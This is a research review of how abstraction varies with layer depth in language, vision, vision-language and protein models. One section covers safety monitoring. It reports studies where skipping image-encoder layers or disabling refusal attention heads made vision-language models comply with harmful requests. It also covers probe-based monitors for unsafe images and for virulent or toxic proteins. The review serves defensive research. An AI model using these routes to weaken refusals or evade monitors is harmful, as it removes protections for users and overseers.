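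The feed-forward networks make their largest additions to the residual stream in the final layers, but these additions don't always make the prediction more confident. In some Pythia models, the logit-lens prediction becomes less certain just before the output, which Lad and colleagues interpret as suppression neurons correcting overconfidence. This correction can also introduce errors, as in earlier studies they cite where models moved from the right token to a wrong one in the final layers.

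## How does abstraction change with depth in vision models?

Much of the early work on depth profiles was on convolutional networks, image classifiers that slide small filters across a picture. The filters in their first layers respond mostly to edges and patches of colour. In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which compares the image regions where a single unit responds strongly with regions that people have labelled as a colour, texture, part or object. Units in the early layers mostly matched colours and textures, while units matching parts and objects became common in the later layers.

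In 2019, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension in convolutional classifiers rises in the early layers and then falls. Valeriani and colleagues report that it is between 13 and 24 at the output. They also cite work showing that an image's nearest neighbours change substantially only in the very last layers, where training on labels pulls images of the same class together. Class information is therefore clearest at the end of these networks. This is expected because a classifier's last layer has to separate the classes, whereas models that learn without labels don't have to do so.

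### Image GPT

Image GPT, which OpenAI released in 2020, learns from images the way a language model learns from text. It converts a shrunken image into a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 512 colours and learns to predict each token from those before it. Valeriani and colleagues ran 90,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet through three versions of the model. At each layer, they measured the intrinsic dimension of the representations and the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belong to the same class.

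In the largest version of Image GPT, the intrinsic dimension rises to 32 in the early layers, falls to a local minimum of 22 between 30% and 40% of the depth, and reaches a second, lower peak near the end. The overlap with class labels peaks at 0.35 at about 40% of the depth, which is about a hundred times the chance level for 300 classes, and then declines towards the output. A dimension of 22 is within the range that Ansuini and colleagues found at the output of convolutional classifiers, so by this measure the middle of Image GPT resembles the end of a classifier.

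The rate at which neighbours change follows a similar pattern. Consecutive blocks share about 70% of an image's neighbours up to 40% depth and about 90% after that, until the neighbours change more again in the last layers. Valeriani and colleagues compare the model to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. On this reading, the second half of Image GPT turns an abstract description back into predictions of particular pixels, much as a language model's late layers predict particular words.

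The smallest version lacks the second peak, so the dimension minimum is a less dependable guide to its best layer, but its class overlap is still highest near 40% depth.

### Five vision transformers compared

Skean and colleagues tested whether other image models share this profile. They trained probes to identify an image's ImageNet class at every layer of five vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares called patches and treat each patch as a token.

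| Model | How it learned | Where probe accuracy is highest |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Predicting human labels | Last layers |
| BEiT | Reconstructing hidden patches | Last layers |
| MAE | Reconstructing hidden patches | Last layers |
| DINOv2 | Matching the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on altered versions of an image | Last layers |
| AIM | Predicting the next patch from earlier ones | Middle layers |

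AIM's matrix-based entropy dips at mid-depth, as Pythia's does. The contrast between AIM and the other two models, BEiT and MAE, supports Skean and colleagues' view that autoregressive training produces the mid-depth peak, because all three are transformers that learn from unlabelled image patches. Image GPT is another autoregressive example. However, the models differ in size and training data, and the test used only one task.

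### Encoders whose best features lie before the output

The choice of task matters a great deal. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe an image and video encoder from Meta. It produces one vector per image and one per caption, and contrastive training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. The team then froze the 50-layer encoder and tested its layers on a range of tasks.

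Layer 47 (94% depth) worked best for answering questions about images with an attached language model, around layer 40 (80%) for detecting objects and estimating distance from the camera, and layer 32 (64%) for tracking an object between video frames. The last layer performed very poorly on some tasks.

Bolya and colleagues traced the tracking result to a change in attention. Up to layer 32, each patch attends mainly to its surroundings. From layer 33, a few background patches become "global" tokens that every other patch attends to. The tracking test matches patches by similarity, so it needs precise local information and gains nothing from these global summaries. Tasks that depend more on meaning can use the summaries, which is why performance on those tasks peaks in later layers. The last few layers assemble the single vector that contrastive training requires.

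Using a vision model's last layer can hurt performance on some tasks but not others. When Bolya and colleagues attached a language model to layer 47 instead of layer 50, the last layer, the average score on charts, documents and diagrams rose from 56.6 to 65.9. The score on general questions about images hardly changed (76.5 against 76.6), and image captioning was slightly better with the last layer.

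They also found a mid-depth peak in DINOv2 on tasks that involve reading text in images. Skean and colleagues found that DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet classes keeps rising with depth. The two findings are compatible because one encoder can peak late for object classes and at mid-depth for something else.

Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, found a similar dependence on the task in six 12-layer encoders. Their method picks three layers one at a time, favouring layers that add information missing from those already picked, and trains one linear classifier on all three. The table shows this classifier's gains, in percentage points, over one that reads only the last layer. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

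| Encoder | Layers chosen for car models | Gain on general objects (Mini-ImageNet) | Gain on car models (Stanford Cars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | 4, 5, 6 | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| DINOv2-S | 7, 10, 11 | 0.6 | 12.3 |
| DINOv3-S | 9, 10, 11 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| MAE-B | 9, 10, 11 | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| DeiT-B | 7, 8, 9 | −0.2 | 19.1 |
| ViT-B | 8, 9, 10 | 0.0 | 10.4 |

The last layer is nearly as good as the three chosen layers combined for classifying general objects, but much worse for telling one car model from another. Part of this gain from combining layers could come from giving the classifier three times as many inputs. In MAE and DINOv3, the chosen layers are the last three, so their results don't support reading the middle of the network. In DINOv2, which provides a clearer test, a classifier on the three chosen layers scored 60.1% on cars, compared with 50.1% for the last three layers and 49.4%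 for the last layer alone.

Batra and colleagues suggest that encoders trained on larger and more varied data spread useful information over more layers. Their results fit this only loosely. DeiT was trained only on ImageNet, yet the method skipped its last layer on both tasks for which they list its chosen layers. Still, it seems clear that accuracy on ImageNet classes is a poor basis for choosing a layer to detect violence or nudity, which are not object classes like ImageNet's.

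### Joining an image encoder to a language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input. In the usual design, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called a connector converts these vectors into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model processes them alongside the text tokens. Engineers first train the connector, then usually train the language model as well on questions and instructions about images, a stage called visual instruction tuning.

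*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) examines where seven vision-language models combine image and text. In one experiment, image tokens skipped a range of the language model's layers unchanged, and text tokens were blocked from attending to them in those layers. Skipping the first six layers left performance above 90% of normal, but skipping about half the network reduced it to the level of a model without the image. When text tokens skipped even a few early layers, performance collapsed. One likely reason for the difference is that image tokens do not need detokenization.

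Palacios and colleagues looked for the layers that hold shared meaning by turning image classification into multiple-choice questions with ten options. They shuffled the letters, so that "dog" might be option A in one question and option B in the next. Two dog images with different correct letters should be neighbours in a layer that represents the animal, but not in a layer that represents the letter the model will output.

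The share of neighbours with the same class reached about 0.9 at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B (roughly 40% depth), layer 16 in InternVL2-8B (50%) and layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (just over 50%). It fell below 0.4 in later layers, as the activations regrouped by answer letter. On other image questions, a linear probe for the correct answer roughly matched the full model's accuracy at similar depths, while the logit lens did so only in later layers. The last layers therefore convert a result that is already linearly readable into the output token, and do little to work out what the picture contains.

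Another comparison supports the idea that these layers represent meaning in a form shared by images and text. Palacios and colleagues asked models the same question twice, once with an image and once with a caption in its place, and used information imbalance to compare how each layer arranged the two sets of prompts. After instruction tuning, the arrangements matched best in the middle layers (6 to 13 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example). Caption activations generally predicted image activations better than the reverse, particularly in later layers.

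Tuning only layers 6 to 16 of the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 98.9% of the performance of full tuning. Tuning all the other layers gave 93.7%, even though there are almost twice as many of them. The gap was smaller in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, where the middle layers gave 100.4% and the others 98.0%. The middle layers had the greatest advantage on tasks that can't be solved without the image. Other researchers have placed the point where image and text combine earlier or later, so the exact boundaries remain in dispute, but probes, interventions and partial training together make a fairly strong case that it lies in the middle layers.

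### Where harmful content becomes detectable

Few studies have traced harmful or sexual content through the layers of an image encoder. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Layer-wise Alignment*. They took the image representation from an intermediate layer of the encoder, skipped the remaining layers, and passed it to the language model. This made harmful answers considerably more likely in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2. They conclude that harmful information is unevenly distributed across the encoder's layers. However, the language model's safety training used the encoder's normal output, so unfamiliar activations might weaken its refusals regardless of what the image shows. The experiment reveals a vulnerability but does not measure how accurately a probe can detect harmful images at each depth.

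Most other evidence comes from the language-model half of vision-language models. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study, examines hazards that arise only when an image and a request are combined. The question "Can I cross now?" and a photograph of a red traffic light are each harmless, but answering yes to the question when shown the photograph is dangerous. The researchers built 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as the colour of the light, and 57 pairs of requests that differ in one word. The model had to say whether each combination of image and request was safe.

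To locate the verdict, they used activation patching, which copies activations from the safe input into a run on the unsafe one. If P is the probability that the model gives to "safe", the recovery is

R = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe).

Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for the safe input and 0.1 for the unsafe one. If patching one layer raises the output for the unsafe input to 0.7, the recovery is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

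In early layers, patching the changed word or image region had the largest effect relative to its size. In the middle layers, the verdict depended on the text after that word or region. Patching the final token did almost nothing (a recovery of 0.01 to 0.03) until a particular layer, after which it restored the safe verdict almost completely (0.91 to 0.96). Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues define the handoff layer as the first layer where average recovery exceeds 0.5. The table gives its position and the first layer where a linear probe on the final token predicts the model's verdict with an AUROC above 0.9. Ranges cover the two kinds of pair.

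| Model | Layers | Handoff layer | Probe AUROC first above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 44–45 (69–70%) | 40–42 (63–66%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 18–19 (64–68%) | 18 (64%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 (54%) | 20–22 (42–46%) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 30 | 17–19 (57–63%) | 16 (53%) |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 52 | 28–29 (54–56%) | 21–29 (40–56%) |

When the models were asked whether the traffic light was red, the answer reached the final token at nearly the same layer as the safety verdict. These models appear to form yes-or-no answers of any kind around this depth, though the safety verdict and the factual answer use different directions in the activations.

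The probe's high AUROC measures agreement with the model's verdict, which is often wrong. The first three models' verdicts had AUROCs of only 0.77 to 0.83 against the correct labels for the image pairs. The probe's AUROC against the same labels was within 0.03 of the model's at the last layer. A monitor built on this probe would therefore miss many of the same hazards as the model.

In most of those misses, the models still perceived the hazard. In 61 of the 78 cases where the first three models judged an unsafe image to be safe, they answered the factual question about the hazard correctly. In nearly all of these 61 cases, activations at the changed image region shifted as much as they did in correctly judged pairs. Activations at the text after the image, however, shifted only 9% to 20% as much. For these hazards, which token position a monitor reads may matter more than which layer it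 reads.

Results are less precise for inputs that are harmful in themselves. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) plotted the final token's activations in MiniGPT-v2-7B for harmful and harmless inputs. The two groups overlapped in the early layers, separated most clearly around layer 15 and mixed again later. The plots used t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so a probe might still separate the groups in the later layers. The harmful and harmless inputs also came from different datasets, one of which presents harmful requests as images of text, so some of the separation may reflect the style of the images.

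Wang and colleagues also found that the attention heads that matter most to refusals are mainly in early layers. Disabling the top five made the model comply with many harmful requests that it had refused. They argue that these models classify an input as safe or unsafe before they have fully interpreted it, which would help explain why adding images makes language models easier to misuse.

In some models, harmful images may not trigger the layers that respond to harmful text. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) compared the activations of harmless and malicious queries in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The activations diverged in certain layers when the malicious content was in the text, but not when it was in the image. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, by contrast, found almost the same direction for hazards in text and in images (cosine similarity 0.92). The results might differ because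 of the models, or because Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues explicitly asked for a safety judgement and estimated the direction only from pairs the model judged correctly.

*When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) reports that a difference-of-means direction in Qwen3-VL-8B best separated safe from unsafe answers at layer 22 of 36 (61% depth) when the model answered directly, with an AUROC of 0.850. When the model could call image-processing tools, the best layer was 27 (75% depth), with an AUROC of 0.942. The tool-use direction still had an AUROC of 0.914 after the experimenters replaced the images that the tools returned with unrelated pictures or noise. It therefore tracks the safety of the model's response and isn't evidence of where the model detects a harmful image.

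An intervention study also found the strongest effect in the middle layers, but by a small margin. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) corrected activations at different depths of LLaVA-OneVision and measured how often attacks still succeeded. The success rate was 21.7% after correcting layers 16 to 24, 23.8% for later layers and 26.8% for early ones.

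The clearest detection results for sexual content come from image generators, which work in the opposite direction from encoders. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied five generators that turn random noise into a picture over 50 steps. At each step, the generators compute activations twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it. Li and colleagues took the difference at one intermediate block, summarised it at steps 5, 10 and 15, and trained a linear classifier on the summaries.

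At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts, the classifier caught 78% to 100% of the unsafe inputs in each collection of nudity prompts and 83% to 100% in each collection of violence prompts, although its training data included no adversarial prompts. A linear classifier can therefore detect such content at step 15 of 50, less than a third of the way through generation. However, each generation step is a complete pass through the network, so step 15 does not correspond to a relative depth of 30%. The classifier also detects the effect of a written prompt, so its accuracy does not carry over to an encoder that receives a finished photograph.

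## How does abstraction change with depth in protein models?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are about 20 kinds. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. Most of these models learn by masked training, as BERT does, but on large databases of natural proteins. For each hidden position, the model assigns a probability to every amino acid that could fill it. If M is the set of hidden positions and x_i is the true amino acid at position i, training reduces the loss

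L = −Σ_(i in M) ln p(x_i | visible positions).

A model that guesses evenly among the 20 amino acids has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0, at each hidden position. Giving the right one a probability of 50% lowers the loss to 0.69. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) explains that masked training suits proteins because an amino acid's role depends on the chain on both sides of it. The training data contain no labels for structure or function, so anything the model represents about them comes from patterns in the sequences.

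### Remote homology in ESM-2

Remote homologs are proteins that inherited a similar structure from a common ancestor but now have very different sequences. They are like sentences that express the same idea in different words, so remote homology is a good counterpart to an abstract concept in text. A layer that places remote homologs close together must represent more than which amino acids occur where.

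Valeriani and colleagues looked for this property in ESM-2, a family of protein language models from Meta. They used 10,256 sequences from 288 superfamilies in SCOPe, a database that sorts protein domains (compact structural units) into superfamilies and then into families of closer relatives. At each layer, they measured the share of a protein's ten nearest neighbours that belonged to its superfamily, excluding neighbours from its own family because those are easy to match. They measured the intrinsic dimension and the turnover of neighbours on another 25,299 proteins.

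| Part of the network | Intrinsic dimension | Neighbours shared by consecutive layers | Overlap with remote homologs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (roughly the first third) | Rises to 20–32, depending on model size, then falls | About 50% | Rises from almost nothing |
| Plateau (more than half of the layers) | 5–7 | Over 90% in the larger models | About 0.8 |
| Last layers | Rises back towards its value at the input | Falls again | 0.4 at the last layer |

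The final rise fits the training task, since the last layers have to recover particular amino acids, much as those of Image GPT have to predict particular pixels. The plateau's low dimension agrees with an earlier estimate of 6 to 12 by Facco and colleagues, who compared protein sequences directly, without a neural network. Valeriani and colleagues suggest that the plateau captures evolutionary variation within groups of related proteins. Four other protein models, including ProtT5 and ESM-1b, had the same pattern of peak, plateau and final rise.

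Homology searches work better in a plateau layer than in the last layer, but the difference is smaller than the drop from 0.8 to 0.4 suggests. In a separate test modelled on an earlier study of ProtT5, Valeriani and colleagues looked up only the nearest neighbour of each protein. Using a plateau layer instead of the last one improved accuracy by about 6%, without further training. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that a search can more easily return one relative than ten results that are mostly relatives.

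### Other properties peak at other depths

Remote homology describes a whole protein, but other properties belong to a single amino acid, such as whether it sits in a helix, or depend on small changes to one protein, such as whether a mutation makes it less stable. In *Feature Reuse and Scaling* (2024), Li, Amini and colleagues ran 370 experiments on how well protein models transfer to such tasks. According to *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language* (2026), they found that ESM-2's performance on tasks that don't concern structure stops improving in the middle layers.

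*Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It covers probes trained on every layer of 13 models for up to 15 tasks, giving 186 combinations of model and task. The last layer was the best choice for a linear probe in only 21% of these combinations. That makes it a poor default, although 21% is still far above chance, which is about 3% for a 33-layer model.

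The averages combine two very different patterns. On most tasks about whole proteins, scores rise steeply over the first few layers, peak between 10% and 90% of the model's depth, and fall in the deepest layers. On tasks about single amino acids, such as predicting local structure or binding sites, scores improve almost to the last layer. Joeres and colleagues attribute the second pattern to the training task, which also concerns single amino acids.

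Joeres and colleagues tested whether probe scores decline in the late layers because the model learned a different task from the one the probe has to predict. They fine-tuned a 150-million-parameter version of ESM-2 on six whole-protein tasks. Probe scores for each task then generally rose all the way to the last layer, while the model became worse at filling in hidden amino acids. The mismatch between tasks therefore seems to cause the late decline, but it doesn't explain why whole-protein tasks peak at such different depths. Shallow layers work best for predicting how mutations affect fluorescence or stability, while recognising a protein's fold and predicting its solubility need fairly deep layers. They leave the reason for these differences open.

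The depth profile changes much less when researchers use a harder version of a task on the same proteins. The profiles for predicting three and eight classes of local structure had a correlation of 0.996. For a protein's location in the cell, the profiles for two-way and ten-way classification had a correlation of 0.978. The correlation was lowest for fluorescence, at 0.681.

Valeriani and colleagues proposed choosing a layer without labels by looking for low intrinsic dimension after the first peak. Joeres and colleagues used the same estimator and found that it did not predict the best layer. For proteins, the original proposal was based only on remote homology, and the plateau covers more than half of the network, so it can rule out layers but can't identify a single one. For mutation effects, the rule could even exclude the best layers, because they are near the input. The early rise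 in dimension also depends on the data. Joeres and colleagues observed it in two varied collections of proteins, but the dimension stayed below 10 in most datasets and layers.

Testing the layers directly takes little labelled data. Probing ESM-2 with 15% of it was consistently enough to find a layer that reached at least 95% of the best score. However, Joeres and colleagues compare and score layers on the same validation data, which probably inflates the gain somewhat.

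Researchers also disagree on whether protein models build up from simple to complex properties. Work at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, placed local structure just after the earliest layers and the meaning of whole domains in the middle layers. Joeres and colleagues found no such fixed order. A relative depth that works for one model family may also be wrong for another. In *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026), the first layers of ESM-2 contribute little to the tasks tested, but in the newer ESMC family they contribute as much as all other layers except the last.

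### What sparse autoencoders find at each layer

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation x from a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i,

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant offset. Most of the f_i are zero for any given amino acid, which makes it easier to see what each feature responds to.

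Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, expanding 320 numbers per amino acid into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. One feature fires in every domain of a certain enzyme family, but at only two positions in each. Because the domains are hundreds of amino acids long, the feature covers only 1.1% of the labelled positions. To credit features like this one, Simon and Zou counted the share of domains detected instead of the share of positions.

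By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a known concept, compared with at most 46 of the model's own neurons. The features covered 143 concepts, while the neurons covered 15. With the model's weights shuffled, no feature matched any of these concepts, so the matches reflect what the model learned in training. These results show that protein models spread most concepts over many neurons, but six layers are too few to conclude much about how abstraction changes with depth.

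In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a 33-layer ESM-2 model. They called a feature family-specific if its activity predicted membership of one protein family with an F1 score above 0.7. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of family members detected. Family-specific features are most common in early-to-middle layers and become rarer towards the output. Features that respond to long stretches of a protein are also more common in earlier layers, while later features tend to respond to short stretches. Both trends fit the loss of remote homology at the end of the network.

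Adams and colleagues also trained probes on the features, and the probes for helices rely on different features at different depths. The layer 4 probe depends most on a feature for proline, an amino acid that correlates with helices because it often sits at their ends. By layer 16, the top features respond to helices themselves.

Deeper layers do not always give a probe more abstract features to use. Probes for heat resistance do worse in the middle layers than in early or late ones. At layer 8, the most useful feature responds to water-repelling amino acids, which help hold a protein's core together. At layer 24, the probe relies mainly on features for individual amino acids, such as glutamine.

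Later projects have moved to larger models. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) covers the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 model that underlies the structure predictor ESMFold. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an autoencoder for layer 60 of a 6-billion-parameter ESMC model. Its 16,384 features, which GPT-5 annotated, include 2,984 for binding sites and 1,189 for catalytic function. Because this autoencoder covers only one layer, it can't show how these concepts develop with depth.

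### Detecting toxins, virulence and drug resistance

In biological models, the most obvious safety-relevant properties are toxicity, virulence (the capacity to cause disease) and resistance to antimicrobial drugs. A monitor could use these properties to flag a risky sequence or design while a model is running. Existing screening tools mostly compare sequences with known hazards or classify finished sequences.

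No published study appears to have measured how well probes detect such hazards at each layer of a protein language model like ESM-2. The closest evidence comes from a model that designs protein structures and a model of DNA.

In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) recorded activations at three of the 18 blocks of RFdiffusion3, a structure-design model, while it processed known proteins. They averaged the activations over each protein and over the generation steps, then trained logistic regressions on the averages to separate virulent proteins from harmless ones of similar length. The dataset had 275 pairs.

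The label "virulent" covers proteins with very different structures and mechanisms, so a probe can score well by memorising families of known toxins. To limit this, Yu and Olson also grouped proteins with similar sequences and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. The table gives the AUROC with and without this grouping.

| Block | Raw activations, random split | Raw activations, related proteins kept together | Sparse autoencoder features, related proteins kept together |
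|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (33%) | 0.722 | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| 8 (44%) | 0.785 | 0.718 | 0.699 |
| 12 (67%) | 0.863 | 0.763 | 0.817 |

At block 6, most of the probe's apparent performance disappears when it can't rely on close relatives of the test proteins. Detection improves by block 12, but scores at that block varied between test sets with a standard deviation of at least 0.10, so the advantage over block 8 is uncertain. Yu and Olson chose the blocks by analogy with language models and tested none after block 12, so detection could keep improving, level off or decline in the final third of the model.

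The upward trend did not recur in RoseTTAFold3, a related model that predicts structures. On a larger set of 1,200 toxic and non-toxic sequences, probes on raw activations had AUROCs of 0.807 at block 12 and 0.803 at block 16, again with related proteins kept together. A specialised classifier that uses only sequences has reached 0.92 on a standard virulence benchmark. The datasets differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to think these probes outperform ordinary screening.

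Evo 2 is a genome model trained to predict the next letter of DNA. Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) tested its 7-billion-parameter version in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*. They probed only layer 26, because other researchers had already trained a sparse autoencoder there. A linear probe detected bacterial virulence genes with an AUROC of 0.833 and drug-resistance genes with an AUROC of 0.888. A probe that learned how much to weight each position reached 0.977 for resistance. It also had a different training objective, so the weighting may not explain the whole gain.

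Guntoro and colleagues used fairly strict controls. They paired nearly every resistance gene with a harmless gene from the same genome, of similar length and with a similar share of the DNA letters G and C. They tested the resistance probes on genomes not used in training, and the virulence probe on species not used in training. The results therefore show that layer 26 carries a usable signal, but they don't show whether another layer would be better.

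In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) probed Evo 2 layer by layer for virulence, using only influenza A data. They found a correlation of at most 0.46, which faded after layer 28.

Detection may be harder for sequences that a model has generated. Guntoro and colleagues trained a probe on DNA generated by an earlier Evo model. The probe had to identify the sequences generated from resistance-related prompts, and its AUROC was only 0.599. The labels describe the prompts, and nobody had verified what the generated sequences do, so inaccurate labels may explain the low score.

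Joeres and colleagues tested probes on designed proteins with laboratory measurements. The probes predicted the activity of one set of artificial enzymes about as well as that of natural ones, but did poorly on another set at every layer. Across the tests, accuracy depended most on whether the probe's own training data included enough similar sequences. A probe trained only on known natural hazards may therefore miss unfamiliar designs, whichever layer it uses.

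## Do the three kinds of model share one depth profile, and what shapes it?

Language, vision and protein models share the first part of their depth profile. Abstract properties are usually hard to read in the first layers and much easier to read by the middle, although the effects of protein mutations are an exception. The models differ mainly near the output, where abstract properties become harder to read in some models and stay as easy to read or become easier in others.

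The table shows the main results side by side. The studies used different measures, such as trained probes for AIM and MAE and nearest neighbours for Image GPT and ESM-2, so small differences in position mean little.

| Model | Training objective | Where abstract content is easiest to read | What the last layers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B | Predict the next token | From the dimension peak (about 20–63% depth) onwards | Choose the next token; sentiment and toxicity stay readable |
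| BERT | Fill in hidden words | An intermediate layer, on embedding tasks | Recover the hidden words |
| Image GPT | Predict the next pixel colour | About 40% depth | Predict colours; class information fades |
| AIM | Predict the next patch | Middle layers | Predict patches; class information fades |
| BEiT | Fill in hidden patches within a single network | Disputed: the last layers, or 58–75% depth | Recover the hidden patches |
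| MAE | Fill in hidden patches through a separate decoder | Last layers of the encoder | Supply the decoder with a description |
| DINOv2 | Match a copy of itself through a head that engineers later discard | Last layers, for object classes | Supply the head with features |
| ViT | Predict human labels | Last layers | Separate the classes |
| ESM-2 | Fill in hidden amino acids | From about a third of the depth almost to the end, for remote homology | Recover amino acids; homology information fades |

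### Does meaning appear at the dimension peak or after it?

Valeriani and colleagues report that meaning is clearest in the low-dimensional layers after the peak in dimensionality. Cheng and colleagues found that it becomes readable at the peak itself, and they present this as evidence against the earlier view.

The two groups mostly studied different kinds of model, so the direct conflict comes from a preliminary test by Valeriani and colleagues of Llama-2-70B on sentences from film reviews. The intrinsic dimension had three peaks and two local minima. A sentence's nearest neighbours were most likely to share its sentiment at the first minimum, at about 30% of the depth. Cheng and colleagues describe a high-dimensional phase in Llama-3-8B that includes this depth. The results therefore differ more on the geometry at that depth than on the depth itself. Even this comparison is loose, because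 Valeriani and colleagues measured dimension on the review sentences, while Cheng and colleagues measured it on general text.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method explain part of the conflict. They read the last token and trained probes, whereas Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and looked at nearest neighbours. An invented example shows how the choice between probes and nearest neighbours could matter. Suppose activations have d independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within a class, and two equally common classes lie 4 units apart along one coordinate. The best linear classifier uses only that coordinate and is right 97.7% of the time, whatever d is.

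Nearest neighbours depend on all the coordinates. In d dimensions, the average squared distance between two examples is 2d if they share a class and 2d + 16 if they do not. With 6 dimensions, these distances are 12 and 28, so examples from different classes are clearly further apart. With 30 dimensions, they are 60 and 76, so class has less influence on which examples are neighbours. Both findings could therefore be correct, with a probe finding a concept at the peak and the concept starting to dominate the neighbours only once the dimension falls.

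This reading also fits a result from Cheng and colleagues, who counted, for each layer, how many of the following layers it could closely predict, judging by nearest neighbours. The count dips around the peak, which suggests that the model is still rearranging its examples there.

The choice of measure can't explain the whole conflict, however, because the late decline appears with trained probes as well as with nearest neighbours. Joeres and colleagues used trained probes on protein models, and scores for whole-protein tasks still fell in the deepest layers. Linear probes on Image GPT also work best in the middle of the network. Averaging over tokens seems an unlikely cause of the conflict, since it did not change the shape of the dimension curve in an image network, but Valeriani and colleagues did not repeat that check on a language model. Settling the matter would require four measurements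 on one language model, one for each combination of pooling method and method of reading the concept.

Later work adds some support for the peak. In speech models, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello found that word meaning is easiest to read in deep layers where the dimension is also high. They also cite a 2026 study by Baroni and colleagues in which the peak is where language models begin to distinguish inputs with nearly the same wording but different grammar. There are theoretical arguments for both sides. Cheng and colleagues note that high dimension lets a representation express more distinctions, while low dimension can make it more robust to noise and its classes easier to separate.

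### Does autoregressive training produce the middle peak?

Skean and colleagues argue that autoregressive training can make a model compress non-local detail at mid-depth and then expand the relevant features again. Their main evidence is the contrast between AIM and the four vision transformers that were not trained autoregressively.

In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025), Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues found the same division with another method, information imbalance, which tests how well one representation predicts another that shares its meaning. The layers with the most shared meaning were in the middle of autoregressive image models and at the end of image encoders. These layers were also the most closely related to a language model's activations for captions of the same images.

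Protein models don't fit the explanation based on autoregressive training. ESM-2 was trained by masking and sees the whole sequence, yet its remote-homology overlap halves at the last layer. Skean and colleagues also report that intermediate layers beat the last one on embedding tasks in every architecture they tested, including BERT, a masked language model that has no strong dip in entropy. Autoregressive training might therefore explain the dip in entropy but not where the most useful features lie.

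ModernBERT, a newer masked language model with 22 layers, is a clearer counterexample. Batra and colleagues trained a classifier on its layers to sort requests by topic. The classifier scored 78.1% with the last layer, 79.2% with the last four layers combined, and 94.5% with four layers that their method chose, most of them near the input. Because the chosen four also beat the last four, the gain doesn't come merely from giving the classifier more numbers.

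### Does the late decline come from rebuilding the input?

A rival explanation is that the depth profile depends on what the last layers have to produce. Valeriani and colleagues liken the last layers of both Image GPT and ESM-2 to an autoencoder's decoder, the half that reconstructs the data. This suggests that abstract content may fade in the last layers when they must reconstruct raw input, but survive when a separate decoder or a discarded head does the reconstruction. No study has tested this hypothesis across all three kinds of model, but experiments on image models test parts of it.

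The masked autoencoder (MAE) provides the most direct test. Its encoder receives only the visible patches of an image, typically a quarter of the total. A smaller decoder takes the encoder's output, adds placeholders for the hidden patches and predicts their pixels. After training, engineers discard the decoder. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) kept the 24-layer encoder the same size and varied the number of decoder layers.

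With one decoder layer, a linear probe on the encoder's output classified 65.5% of ImageNet images correctly. Accuracy rose to 70.0% with two layers and 73.5% with eight, but didn't improve further with twelve. Kaiming He and colleagues explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, so a deep enough decoder can handle that work and leave the encoder's output more abstract. When they fine-tuned the whole encoder, decoder depth hardly mattered (84.8% with one layer and 84.9% with eight), because the encoder's last layers could adapt to the new task.

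The experiment is the best evidence for the hypothesis because it changes one part of the design and has the expected effect. But it concerns only the encoder's output, so it doesn't show whether a shallow decoder also moves the best layer towards the middle. According to *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025), a masked autoencoder with lower reconstruction error doesn't necessarily give higher probe accuracy, and the best decoder has far fewer layers than the encoder.

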